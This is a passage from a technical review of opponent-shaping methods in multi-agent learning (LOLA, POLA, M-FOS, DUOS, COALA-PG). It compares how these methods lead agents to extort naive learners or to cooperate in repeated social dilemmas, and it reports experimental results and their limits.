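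Agents trained with a rival method, competitive gradient descent, defected at both rates. Willi and colleagues proved that this method corresponds to higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping term. Its inventors had described it as equivalent to higher-order LOLA.

### The same policy with different parameters

Two neural networks with different weights can represent the same policy, but a LOLA update may turn them into very different policies because it measures the size of a step by how much the weights change. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that had the same architecture and behaviour. After one LOLA update with identical settings, their probabilities of cooperating were far apart.

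The problem also affects policies that are simple tables of five log-odds. Zhao and colleagues changed the coordinates so that one parameter raised one of the five probabilities and lowered the other four. The new coordinates could still represent every policy, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat.

Their alternative, proximal LOLA or POLA, penalises changes in the policy instead of changes in the parameters. At each update, agent 1 solves:

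new θ₁ = the θ that maximises V₁(θ, reply to θ) − β_out × D(current policy 1, policy given by θ)

The reply comes from a similar problem for the co-player:

reply to θ = the φ that maximises V₂(θ, φ) − β_in × D(current policy 2, policy given by φ)

The divergence D measures how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change. The two β values control how strongly the objective penalizes large changes. If each problem has a single solution, two sets of parameters that represent the same policy lead to the same new policy. LOLA is the special case that replaces both payoffs with first-order approximations and D with the squared distance between parameters.

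Solving these problems exactly usually takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them. In the simplest version, called outer POLA, the co-player replies with a single gradient step, and agent 1 takes repeated gradient steps on its own objective until its policy stops changing. The table shows the probabilities of cooperating after training in a game equivalent to the one Foerster and colleagues used. Each row is an average over both agents in 20 runs.

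| Method and policy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed coordinates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, changed coordinates | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

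LOLA learned exact tit-for-tat with an ordinary tabular policy. After the change of coordinates, it learned to cooperate only when it had just cooperated and the co-player had defected (CD), which rewards exploitation. With neural networks, its averages probably mix runs that learned to reciprocate with runs that learned to defect. Outer POLA found reciprocal policies in all of these settings, though with neural networks it was much more forgiving than tit-for-tat after CD.

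LOLA's performance with neural networks also depends on the payoffs. In this game c/b is one half. After mutual cooperation, the networks cooperated only 3% of the time when Zhao and colleagues raised c/b to about 0.82, but 97% of the time when they lowered it to 0.25. When c/b is low, less responsiveness is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so an imprecise update is more likely to succeed.

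Zhao and colleagues next used recurrent networks that could remember the whole match, and estimated the updates from sampled play. They trained ten pairs of agents with each method. Some LOLA pairs learned to reciprocate, but many always defected. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defected. They did about as well when they had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves. POLA also succeeded in the Coin Game.

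POLA's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. In these experiments, Zhao and colleagues took 200 gradient steps to approximate one POLA update, and they simulated new matches for each step. A run took 8 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and about a day in the Coin Game. Both LOLA and POLA differentiate through the co-player's learning step, whereas successors such as Advantage Alignment need only first-order gradients.

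### How far to look ahead

Hutter varied the look-ahead rate while keeping the actual learning rate at 1. The game was a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, in which each agent could predict how the other would act towards it. A policy had four probabilities:

- acting on a prediction of the co-player's move;
- cooperating when not using a prediction;
- cooperating after predicting cooperation;
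- cooperating after predicting defection.

Hutter made the agents choose without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time to stop them from predicting each other forever. Predictions play the same role here as the co-player's last move does in the repeated game, where Hutter reports similar results.

Hutter tested seven look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs at each rate and 1,000 updates per run. At the lowest rates, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation became more likely as the rate rose and was almost certain at a rate of about 3, or three times the actual learning rate. At higher rates it was still the most likely outcome, but other outcomes became more common. Full cooperation would have earned 30, and the average payoff for two LOLA learners was 28.8 at a rate of 1, 29.8 at 3, 29.0 at 10 and 23.9 at 30.

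Using a rate above the actual learning rate is equivalent to projecting several of the co-player's updates ahead in a straight line. This strengthens the shaping term, but a long projected step predicts the co-player's future parameters poorly. The best ratio, 3, probably depends on the game and parameters, since scaling up the payoffs also strengthens shaping relative to the naive gradient.

Agents had little reason to keep raising their look-ahead rates to outdo each other. A LOLA learner with a rate of 3 did not earn more on average than a co-player with a rate of 1, and 3 was close to the best choice against every rate Hutter tested.

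Shaping also helped agents keep cooperating. In another experiment, Hutter started pairs of agents close to a policy that copies the predicted move, so they cooperated from the beginning. Naive learners began to lose cooperation after a few hundred updates, while LOLA learners maintained it for all 1,000. Shaping counteracts the drift towards too much forgiveness that undermines cooperation between naive learners.

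Shaping is riskier in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With first-order LOLA and large look-ahead rates, both agents tended to drive straight ahead, the worst outcome for both. SOS had the same problem.

### Moving the boundary between basins

LOLA can be understood as changing which starting points lead to cooperation. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues tested this idea in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) using Meta-MAPG, a related method that differentiates through several future updates. Meta-MAPG adds two terms to the naive gradient. The own-learning term reflects how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates. The peer-learning term, which corresponds to LOLA's shaping term, reflects how that policy affects the co-player's later updates.

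Shcherbinin and colleagues switched each term on and off in 100 runs that used the same starting points for every method. They tested the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, a game in which the best reply is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

| Terms added to the naive gradient | Cooperation in Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
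| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

This is good evidence that the peer-learning term causes the improvement. The difference between 32% and 37% is well within the statistical uncertainty. In Stag Hunt, each player's policy has only one parameter, so Shcherbinin and colleagues could map the basins directly on a grid of 441 starting points. Adding both terms switched 72 points from defection to cooperation and none from cooperation to defection. Most of the 72 lay along the old boundary between the basins. Increasing the naive learning rate to match the size of the Meta-MAPG steps did not have this effect, so the direction of the steps must matter.

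The mathematical explanation is weaker than the experiments. Shcherbinin and colleagues proved that the extra terms enlarge a region around a cooperative equilibrium from which learning is guaranteed to converge, provided that the terms pull towards the equilibrium in a precise sense. They did not measure whether this condition held. In Stag Hunt, they checked only that the first peer-learning step generally pointed towards cooperation, and they made no such check in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also covers only a small area around the equilibrium, whereas the starting points that changed outcome were mostly near the distant boundary.

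Because the peer-learning term can shift the equilibrium, Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest using it early in training and then phasing it out. They proved that if the agents are already close enough to a suitable equilibrium, ordinary gradient learning will converge to it. In 80 runs of Stag Hunt, 42.5% of pairs cooperated when the term was phased out and 41.25% when it stayed on.

That schedule may not work in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof requires the naive gradient to pull the agents back after any small change in their policies. Among reactive strategies, tit-for-tat and its generous variants form a continuous line of equilibria, and if two fully cooperative players become more or less forgiving along that line, the gradient doesn't pull them back. Hutter's naive learners lost cooperation even though they started close to a reciprocal policy.

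The tests with neural networks add little support. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Shcherbinin and colleagues describe as short and memoryless, all 25 runs of every method ended in mutual defection. In the cooking game Overcooked, the peer-learning term alone gave the highest average score, but a single run accounted for nearly all of that score.

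## M-FOS and DUOS: learning how to influence another learner over many matches

LOLA accounts only for the co-player's next update. An agent can plan much further ahead if it treats the co-player's entire learning process as a game in which each match is one move. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) plays this larger game with a neural network that picks a new policy after every match. A recent successor, DUOS, instead learns a rule for updating its policy. Both exploit naive learners heavily, and they cooperate with agents of the same type when their training has included such co-players.

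### A game whose moves are policies

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call the larger game the meta-game. It has the same parts as the repeated game, one level up:

| | Repeated game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A round | A match, after which both players change their policies |
| What the agent observes | The last outcome | Both players' policies in the last match |
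| What the agent chooses | Cooperate or defect | Its policy for the next match |
| Reward for one step | The payoff of the round | The expected payoff of the match |
| One episode | A match | The co-player's learning lifetime, here 100 matches |

The agent maximises the sum of its payoffs over the lifetime, so it can accept a low payoff in an early match if this changes what the co-player learns and raises its own payoffs in later matches. The co-player's learning rule is part of the environment, so the agent doesn't need to know it or differentiate through it.

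M-FOS trains in this way:

1. Draw random starting policies for both players.
2. Calculate both players' payoffs for a match between these policies.
3. Let the co-player update its policy with its own learning rule.
4. Feed both players' old policies into the M-FOS network, which outputs its player's next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 matches.
6. Adjust the network's weights to raise the total payoff, then start again with new random policies.

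The network is small, with one hidden layer of 256 units. It takes in ten probabilities, five for each player, and outputs five. Its weights stay fixed during a lifetime, so it steers the co-player only through the sequence of policies it outputs. Lu and colleagues trained the weights with two general-purpose methods. One was a genetic algorithm, and the other was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy change.

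### How M-FOS exploits a naive learner

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same learner. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the M-FOS experiment and obtained almost the same scores, about −0.48 and −2.17.

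The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which guarantees a payoff of at least −2. A fixed extortion strategy can't hold a player below that payoff for long, because the player eventually finds a better reply. M-FOS kept changing its policy. It first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner took one gradient step after each match, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

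To remove this lag, Lu and colleagues showed the co-player M-FOS's next policy in advance and let it take a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than the −1 for mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs now fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

The results against LOLA are less consistent. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When trained with PPO, it scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is close to full cooperation. LOLA is evidently exploitable, but M-FOS doesn't always learn to exploit it, even after a long search through the meta-game.

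M-FOS's performance also depends on whether it can choose its first policy. In the game of chicken, LOLA usually commits to driving straight ahead after a single update. M-FOS normally starts each lifetime with a random policy, so it can't prevent this, and it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

### The curriculum from naive learners to self-play

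Two M-FOS agents that train against each other are again independent learners, except that each move now sets a policy for a whole episode. Lu and colleagues expected the outcome to depend heavily on the networks' initial weights, with the usual risk of a bad equilibrium, so they introduced self-play gradually. An M-FOS agent faces a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise, and λ falls from 1 to 0 during training.

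In the original code for the prisoner's dilemma, λ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches zero at update 667 of 1,024. Each update uses 4,096 lifetimes. The two M-FOS agents have separate networks, and each trains only on its own reward.

At the end of this curriculum, pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −1.01, and their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. The same method leads to exploitation or reciprocity depending on who the agents train against, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes. Meulemans and colleagues later explained the curriculum's success by showing that extortion turns into cooperation when two learning-aware agents meet.

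Lee and colleagues measured how much the curriculum matters. They scored pairs of identical agents on a scale from 0 for the worst method in their tournament to 1 for the best. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005, slightly below a pair of naive learners (0.031). M-FOS agents trained with the curriculum were not in the tournament but would have scored 1.028, or 2.99 per round in a game where full cooperation yields 3.

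This comparison shows that skill at exploiting naive learners doesn't lead to cooperation by itself. It doesn't isolate the effect of the gradual transition, because the low-scoring agents had never trained against another M-FOS agent. Isolating that effect would require a third group that trained in self-play from the first update.

### Shaper: one memory for the whole lifetime

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS can see the co-player's exact policy, which a real agent rarely can. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues used a version that works from observations, with one network to process the last match and another to choose moves. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merged the two networks into a single recurrent network called Shaper.

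Shaper keeps its memory between matches and clears it only at the end of a lifetime, so the memory can hold both the moves in the current match and signs of how the co-player has changed since earlier ones. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well.

In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper averaged −0.1 against naive learners, which averaged −2.8. M-FOS scored −0.6 in the same test, and an agent without memory scored −1.0. In another test, the co-player stopped learning after two matches. Shaper responded by switching to exploiting the co-player's fixed policy, and scored −0.8. When Khan and colleagues cleared Shaper's memory after each match, its score fell to −1.25.

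Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. An agent without memory did about as well as Shaper, because the positions of players and coins often reveal what just happened. A well-trained agent could also reach every coin first, which stopped a new co-player from learning anything.

### What DUOS learns

M-FOS and Shaper both store their way of learning in the same network that chooses policies or moves. DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) uses two networks. One holds the agent's policy, and the other, the update rule, determines how that policy changes after each match. The update rule has 14,881 weights, which stay fixed after training, while each lifetime starts with a new random policy.

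After a match of 20 rounds, the rule receives four measurements for each of the five situations in a memory-one policy:

- the share of rounds spent in that situation;
- an estimate of how often the co-player cooperated there;
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there;
- the agent's average reward there.

It also receives the agent's average reward for the match and its payoff table, and it carries a memory from match to match. It never receives the co-player's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule, so it has to infer what sort of co-player it faces from the moves it observes.

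The output is a number y between −1 and 1 for each situation:

new log-odds of cooperating = old log-odds + y

The agent then refits its policy network to the new log-odds. DUOS gets y from whatever rule earned the most in training, rather than from the payoff gradient a naive learner would use. The limits on y also keep behaviour from changing too abruptly. One update can raise the probability of cooperating from 50% to at most 73%, and going from 50% to 99% takes at least five matches.

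### How Lee and colleagues trained the rule

A training lifetime has 100 matches. The objective is a weighted sum of the values V₀ to V₁₀₀ of the agent's policies after 0 to 100 updates:

objective = Σ wₖ·Vₖ, where wₖ = ¼ × (sum of 1/(h + 1) over the horizons h of at least k)

Lee and colleagues average the agent's payoff over each of four horizons, h = 10, 25, 50 and 100, and then average the four results. Each of the first 11 policies therefore counts 16 times as much as each of the last 50, so the objective favours rules that work quickly. The later policies still count enough to penalise a rule that does well early and then deteriorates.

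To improve the rule, Lee and colleagues add random noise to its outputs and run each lifetime four times from the same starting policies. If the reward after a particular change is higher than the average in the other three runs, they make such changes more likely. Like M-FOS, this method avoids differentiating through the co-player's learning.

The co-players come from a fixed mixture. The co-player is a copy of DUOS in 40% of lifetimes and a naive learner in another 40%. In 10% it plays a fixed strategy that almost always cooperates, and in the remaining 10% a fixed strategy that almost always defects.

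After 800 training steps, Lee and colleagues add six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round, they freeze the rule and train a new network to earn as much as possible against it. This exploiter can see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then train the rule for 200 more steps against a new mixture of 30% exploiters, 30% self-play, 25% naive learners and 15% fixed strategies.

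The exploiter rounds clearly helped in repeated Matching Pennies, where they cut how much a fresh exploiter could gain from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DUOS's average tournament score there also barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18. The behaviour described below therefore probably comes from the original mixture.

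### A naive learner that cooperates with a defector

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and a naive learner both start by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. This naive learner takes larger learning steps than any that DUOS trained against.

Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy alone could produce this result by replaying the lifetimes with that policy from the first match onwards. The naive learner started from the same policy as before.

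| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, all matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, all matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

A naive learner would normally learn to defect against a co-player that mostly defects, and it does so when it faces DUOS's final policy from the start. The learner's cooperation must therefore depend on the policies that DUOS played earlier. This is good evidence of shaping, although a fixed policy can also make a naive learner cooperate, as Press and Dyson's extortioner did.

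DUOS's rewards show that it gains by changing. A player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, and if the naive learner earned just that, DUOS could earn at most 4.33. DUOS earned 4.39 in the last match, so the naive learner must have earned less than it could have secured by defecting. Like M-FOS, DUOS benefits from the delay in its co-player's learning. It is harder to say how, because Lee and colleagues plot rewards and the frequencies of joint actions but not the five probabilities behind them.

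### Cooperation between copies, and who gets the credit

Two copies of DUOS, each starting from its own random policy, both cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Rules from separate training runs follow similar paths when paired, so the two learners don't need identical weights to cooperate.

In self-play, Lee and colleagues credit both agents with the mean of their two payoffs, so the training that produced this cooperation was not selfish. In a single round of the donation game, cooperating more often lowers a player's own payoff but raises the mean payoff by (b − c)/2 for each unit of extra cooperation. Training on the mean therefore leads to cooperation even when there is no later round in which to reciprocate.

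In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, in a symmetric game, training a policy against itself and adjusting both sides at once is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards. They use this kind of self-play to encourage their agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues likewise describe their self-play objective as one of common interest.

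DUOS is therefore selfish in a limited sense. Once deployed, it uses only its own payoffs, but its rule was shaped partly by training that weighted the co-player's payoff equally with its own. So the 99.8% figure is weak evidence that self-interest alone leads two learners to stop defecting. M-FOS with its curriculum is better evidence because each of its two networks trained on its own reward.

The choice of reward alone can determine the outcome. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS shaped every co-player it was tested with into full cooperation when it trained on the players' average reward, but extorted them when it trained on its own.

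However, shared credit doesn't explain everything DUOS does. In the other 60% of its original training lifetimes, DUOS received credit only for its own payoff, and a rule that always led to cooperation would have done badly there. The finished rule exploits naive learners and cooperates with copies of itself without being given the opponent's type. The missing experiment would credit each copy with only its own payoff and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

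Lee and colleagues trained a variant entirely in self-play, with shared credit throughout. Its copies reached full cooperation by match 9 or 10, not much later than the limits on y allow. But training didn't reward reciprocity any more than unconditional cooperation, because the variant never played against a defector or a naive learner. Aghajohari and colleagues make the same objection to sharing rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, expecting it to produce constant cooperation rather than something like tit-for-tat.

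The two methods also differ in when agents shift to cooperation. M-FOS agents trained with the curriculum cooperate almost fully from the first match of a new lifetime, so they moved away from defection while their networks were training. In DUOS, the two copies start every lifetime with random policies, and the rule moves them towards cooperation each time.

### The tournament and its limits

Lee and colleagues also entered DUOS in tournaments against other learning methods. In the prisoner's dilemma it had the highest average score, 2.18 per round, ahead of 1.96 for a version of LOLA that infers its co-player's policy. These are some of its results:

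| Co-player | DUOS's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA, inferring the policy | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS, trained against naive learners | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA, inferring the policy | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings and still came first, much as tit-for-tat had done in Axelrod's tournaments. It beat the naive learner, and would have led even without that entrant, with an average of 1.93, followed by LOLA with 1.83. But DUOS cooperated far less with M-FOS, Shaper and POLA than with other DUOS agents. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, so they had no reason to learn reciprocity.

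DUOS also had the best average over five games, but it did not win any of the other four. Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for each game except chicken and Stag Hunt, where they reused the rule from the prisoner's dilemma. The reused rule came third out of seven in chicken and fifth in Stag Hunt. A rule trained on chicken earned more than the reused rule in a smaller field, 2.11 compared with 1.81, but it did so by giving way to co-players that drove straight ahead. A fresh exploiter could gain 0.89 per round from the chicken-trained rule, compared with 0.02 from the reused one.

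The Coin Game has too many situations for DUOS to output a separate change for each. Instead, it outputs multipliers between −1 and 1 for a learning step computed by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when better-than-expected rewards follow them. Training pushed every multiplier to between 0.99 and 1.00, which left the REINFORCE step almost unchanged. DUOS therefore behaved like a naive learner and lost to both M-FOS and Shaper. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because the rule can only rescale the REINFORCE step.

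The ranking also depends on how well Lee and colleagues could reproduce the competing methods. They excluded Advantage Alignment, which matched its published results in none of six runs, and LOQA, which did so in only one of six. They included Shaper, although it fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma. They included COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, only in the prisoner's dilemma, using a reconstruction that exploited naive learners but did not reproduce the published result for mixed groups. The M-FOS curriculum worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but reached its target in only one of three Coin Game runs with the original code.

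## Mixed groups of opponents: how mutual extortion turns into cooperation

M-FOS agents learned to cooperate after a curriculum that began with naive learners, even though training against naive learners alone taught them only to exploit. Meulemans and colleagues explain how exploitation can lead to cooperation. To extort a naive learner, an agent has to reciprocate some of the learner's cooperation. When two such agents train against each other, each does better by cooperating.

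### Two gradients in one update

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, using memory-one policies and exact gradients. The threshold c/b is one half. A learning-aware agent keeps its policy θ₁ fixed while a randomly initialised naive learner takes a series of gradient steps against it. The agent then differentiates its total payoff through all of those steps. Against another learning-aware agent, it follows the ordinary payoff gradient. In a mixed group it combines the two:

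step for θ₁ = w × d/dθ₁ [V₁(θ₁, φ₀) + V₁(θ₁, φ₁) + … + V₁(θ₁, φ_M)] + (1 − w) × ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here φ₀ is the naive learner's starting policy, φ₁ to φ_M are its policies after each step, and w is the weight on naive co-players. Every policy after φ₀ depends on θ₁, so the first term includes how the agent's policy affects what the naive learner learns.

The two terms push in different directions, depending on what the agents already do:

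| Co-player | If the agents always defect | If the agents extort |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Begin to return cooperation | Keep extorting |
| Another learning-aware agent | No pull away from defection | Cooperate more |

Without naive learners (w = 0), the learning-aware agents' update rule reduces to the plain gradient that naive learners use. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection across 32 random seeds. In this model, they had no learning by co-players to take into account, because every co-player kept its policy fixed for the whole lifetime.

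### From defection to extortion

Agents trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started by always defecting. Defecting forever teaches a naive learner to defect too, which leaves both with nothing. An agent earns more by making cooperation worthwhile for the learner and keeping most of the gain.

The policies resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula for those strategies to the policies from 64 training runs. The formula fitted these policies well but random policies poorly. An exact match was unlikely, because Press and Dyson's formula concerns long-run average payoffs against a given co-player, whereas these agents were rewarded throughout the naive learner's training.

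In this game, the extortion strategies that never cooperate after a defection are reactive strategies with no forgiveness and a reciprocity of (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), where χ is the extortion factor. Their responsiveness is always above one half, so a naive learner's gradient points towards cooperation. The table shows average payoffs once the learner always cooperates. Its last column is for two copies of the extorter and uses the circular paths that identical reactive learners follow.

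| Extortion factor | Reciprocity | Extorter's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Where two copies end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Full cooperation |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0.43 | Full cooperation |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.14 | Cooperating in 16% of rounds |

### From extortion to cooperation

Two extorters with no forgiveness earn almost nothing from each other, because any run of cooperation eventually ends and neither restarts it. Their rewards are similar to those of two players who always defect, but their gradients are very different. With an extortion factor of 3, each player faces a co-player with a responsiveness of 0.71, so each gains by forgiving more, initially at a rate of 0.875 points per round for each unit of forgiveness. As cooperation becomes more common, reciprocity also rises, and the pair ends at generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of 0.29.

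This calculation assumes reactive strategies and no discounting. It suggests that two identical extorters reach full cooperation if their extortion factor is below about 4.6. Harsher extorters are barely responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and they stop short of full cooperation when their responsiveness falls to one half.

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners until they became extorters, then trained two of these extorters against each other. Both shifted to cooperating. The same happened when an extorter trained against itself.

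The name "mutual extortion" is slightly misleading. Neither agent adapts during a lifetime, so neither can shape the other within it, and both follow the plain gradient. But they start from a different point than an ordinary pair of naive learners, because training against naive learners has left them responsive enough for the plain gradient to point towards cooperation.

### Why defection is unstable in a mixed group

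Agents that trained against naive learners and each other at the same time also learned to cooperate. To see why they didn't keep defecting, Meulemans and colleagues calculated the gradient for agents that always defect, with probabilities limited to the range from 0 to 1. The only probability that would change is that of cooperating after the agent has defected and the co-player has cooperated (DC).

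Raising this probability rewards naive learners for cooperating. It doesn't lower the agent's payoff against another agent that always defects, because that opponent never cooperates and so DC never occurs. The other learning-aware agents therefore don't counteract the incentive from naive learners, and any positive weight on naive learners is enough to move the agent out of defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, but it isn't one here because each agent's objective also includes its payoffs from naive learners.

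Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this with eight training runs in which the agents initially cooperated about 1% of the time in every situation. The parameters for rewarding a co-player's cooperation rose quickly, and the agents learned to shape naive learners. The probability of opening with cooperation rose later, and the learning-aware agents reached full cooperation with each other only then. Meulemans and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

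The delay makes sense because an agent can shape a naive learner without cooperating first. Opening with cooperation benefits an agent when its co-player is responsive enough to cooperate in return, which requires a responsiveness above 0.53 at a discount factor of 0.95. Until both agents open cooperatively, their matches still consist mostly of defection, so their rewards against each other change little in response to the change in responsiveness that has already made cooperation worthwhile.

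Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved to slightly different policies that shaped naive learners faster over 20 learning steps. These agents still cooperated fully with each other.

Naive learners may be needed to get agents out of defection but not to keep them cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues conclude more broadly that naive learners are essential for full cooperation, but in their experiment with two extorters, the agents moved to cooperation after the naive learners had gone. M-FOS agents also cooperated at the end of their curriculum, when they no longer met naive learners.

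### The COALA-PG gradient

Memory-one agents can't both cooperate fully with each other and keep extorting a naive learner that always cooperates. If they always cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC), they also cooperate fully with that learner. Agents need a longer memory to treat the two kinds of co-player differently. Recurrent networks provide that memory, but exact gradients are no longer available for them.

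COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) estimates the gradient from sampled play, without second derivatives or the co-player's parameters. The main difficulty is that naive learners usually update from a batch of B matches played in parallel. A single move affects the rest of its own match and also slightly changes the co-player's next update, which affects all B matches in the next batch.

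The gradient adds up the following quantity over every move in every parallel match:

(gradient of the move's log-probability) × [(1/B) × F + (1/B) × G]

F is the reward from that move to the end of the current match. G is the reward from all later matches, summed over the whole batch. Dividing G by B gives an average, which reflects how the co-player's update changes all the parallel matches. Rewards from the other current matches are left out because a move can't affect them before the co-player updates, so they would only add noise.

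Summing over matches keeps the shaping signal the same size as the batch grows. The co-player averages its update over B matches, so one move changes that update by only about 1/B, and averaging these small effects again would make them vanish in large batches. Dividing F by B stops the immediate rewards from overwhelming the shaping signal.

The table compares how the two parts of the gradient grow with batch size under three rules. The batch-unaware rule treats each parallel match as if it were the only one. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS rule from the public code.

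| Rule | Effect on the current match | Effect through the co-player's learning |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | About 1 | About 1 |
| Batch-unaware | About 1 | About 1/B |
| M-FOS | About B | About 1 |

Both alternatives underweight shaping by a factor of B, which explains why they performed identically against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient during training and found them balanced only under COALA-PG.

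### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The sampled experiments used matches of 10 rounds, lifetimes of 20 matches and batches of 16. COALA-PG agents and naive learners had the same type of recurrent network, but COALA-PG agents remembered the whole lifetime, while naive learners remembered only the current match. The agents didn't know which kind of co-player they were facing.

When they trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents trained with the other two rules. There was little defection early in a lifetime, and the COALA-PG agents exploited this towards its end. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less.

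In the mixed experiment, four learning-aware agents trained together and met naive learners in three quarters of their games. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and to extort naive learners. Learning-aware agents trained with the M-FOS or batch-unaware rule defected against each other. COALA-PG agents also defected when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners. These results come from five seeds.

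The M-FOS rule's failure here is consistent with its earlier success, because the earlier work used exact payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and so avoided the batch problem. The failure also depended on the co-player. When Meulemans and colleagues trained M-FOS and COALA-PG agents against each other and against naive learners, both types of agent averaged about 0.85 per round, close to the payoff of 1 for full cooperation.

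### Cleaning a river

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a game in which cooperation requires a sequence of actions. Two agents share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it accumulates. With three or more patches of dirt, no apples grow.

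The river starts with three patches, so somebody has to clean before anyone can harvest. Each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can also try to zap a nearby co-player, and a successful zap freezes the co-player for five steps.

Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other rules. They got the naive learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, so the naive learners also earned more than they did against the other agents.

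In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the other rules. They also zapped less than in the experiment with only naive co-players. Both experiments used five seeds.

The naive learners in the mixed experiment began as copies of the current learning-aware agents, because they would have learned too slowly to be useful if they had started from scratch. They already knew how to play, even though they didn't take their co-players' learning into account. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a group with inexperienced naive learners would also reach cooperation.

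### Why LOLA cooperates with a short look-ahead

Two LOLA learners can cooperate without meeting a naive learner because each one simulates a naive learner in its update. The version that Meulemans and colleagues analysed simulates M steps of learning:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_M), with Δ_q = α × ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_{q−1})

The second formula uses the agent's own return, V₁, in both the preprint and the conference paper by Meulemans and colleagues, apparently by mistake. Their appendix describes naive learners as increasing their own returns. The original method, in *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018), also uses the co-player's return, V₂.

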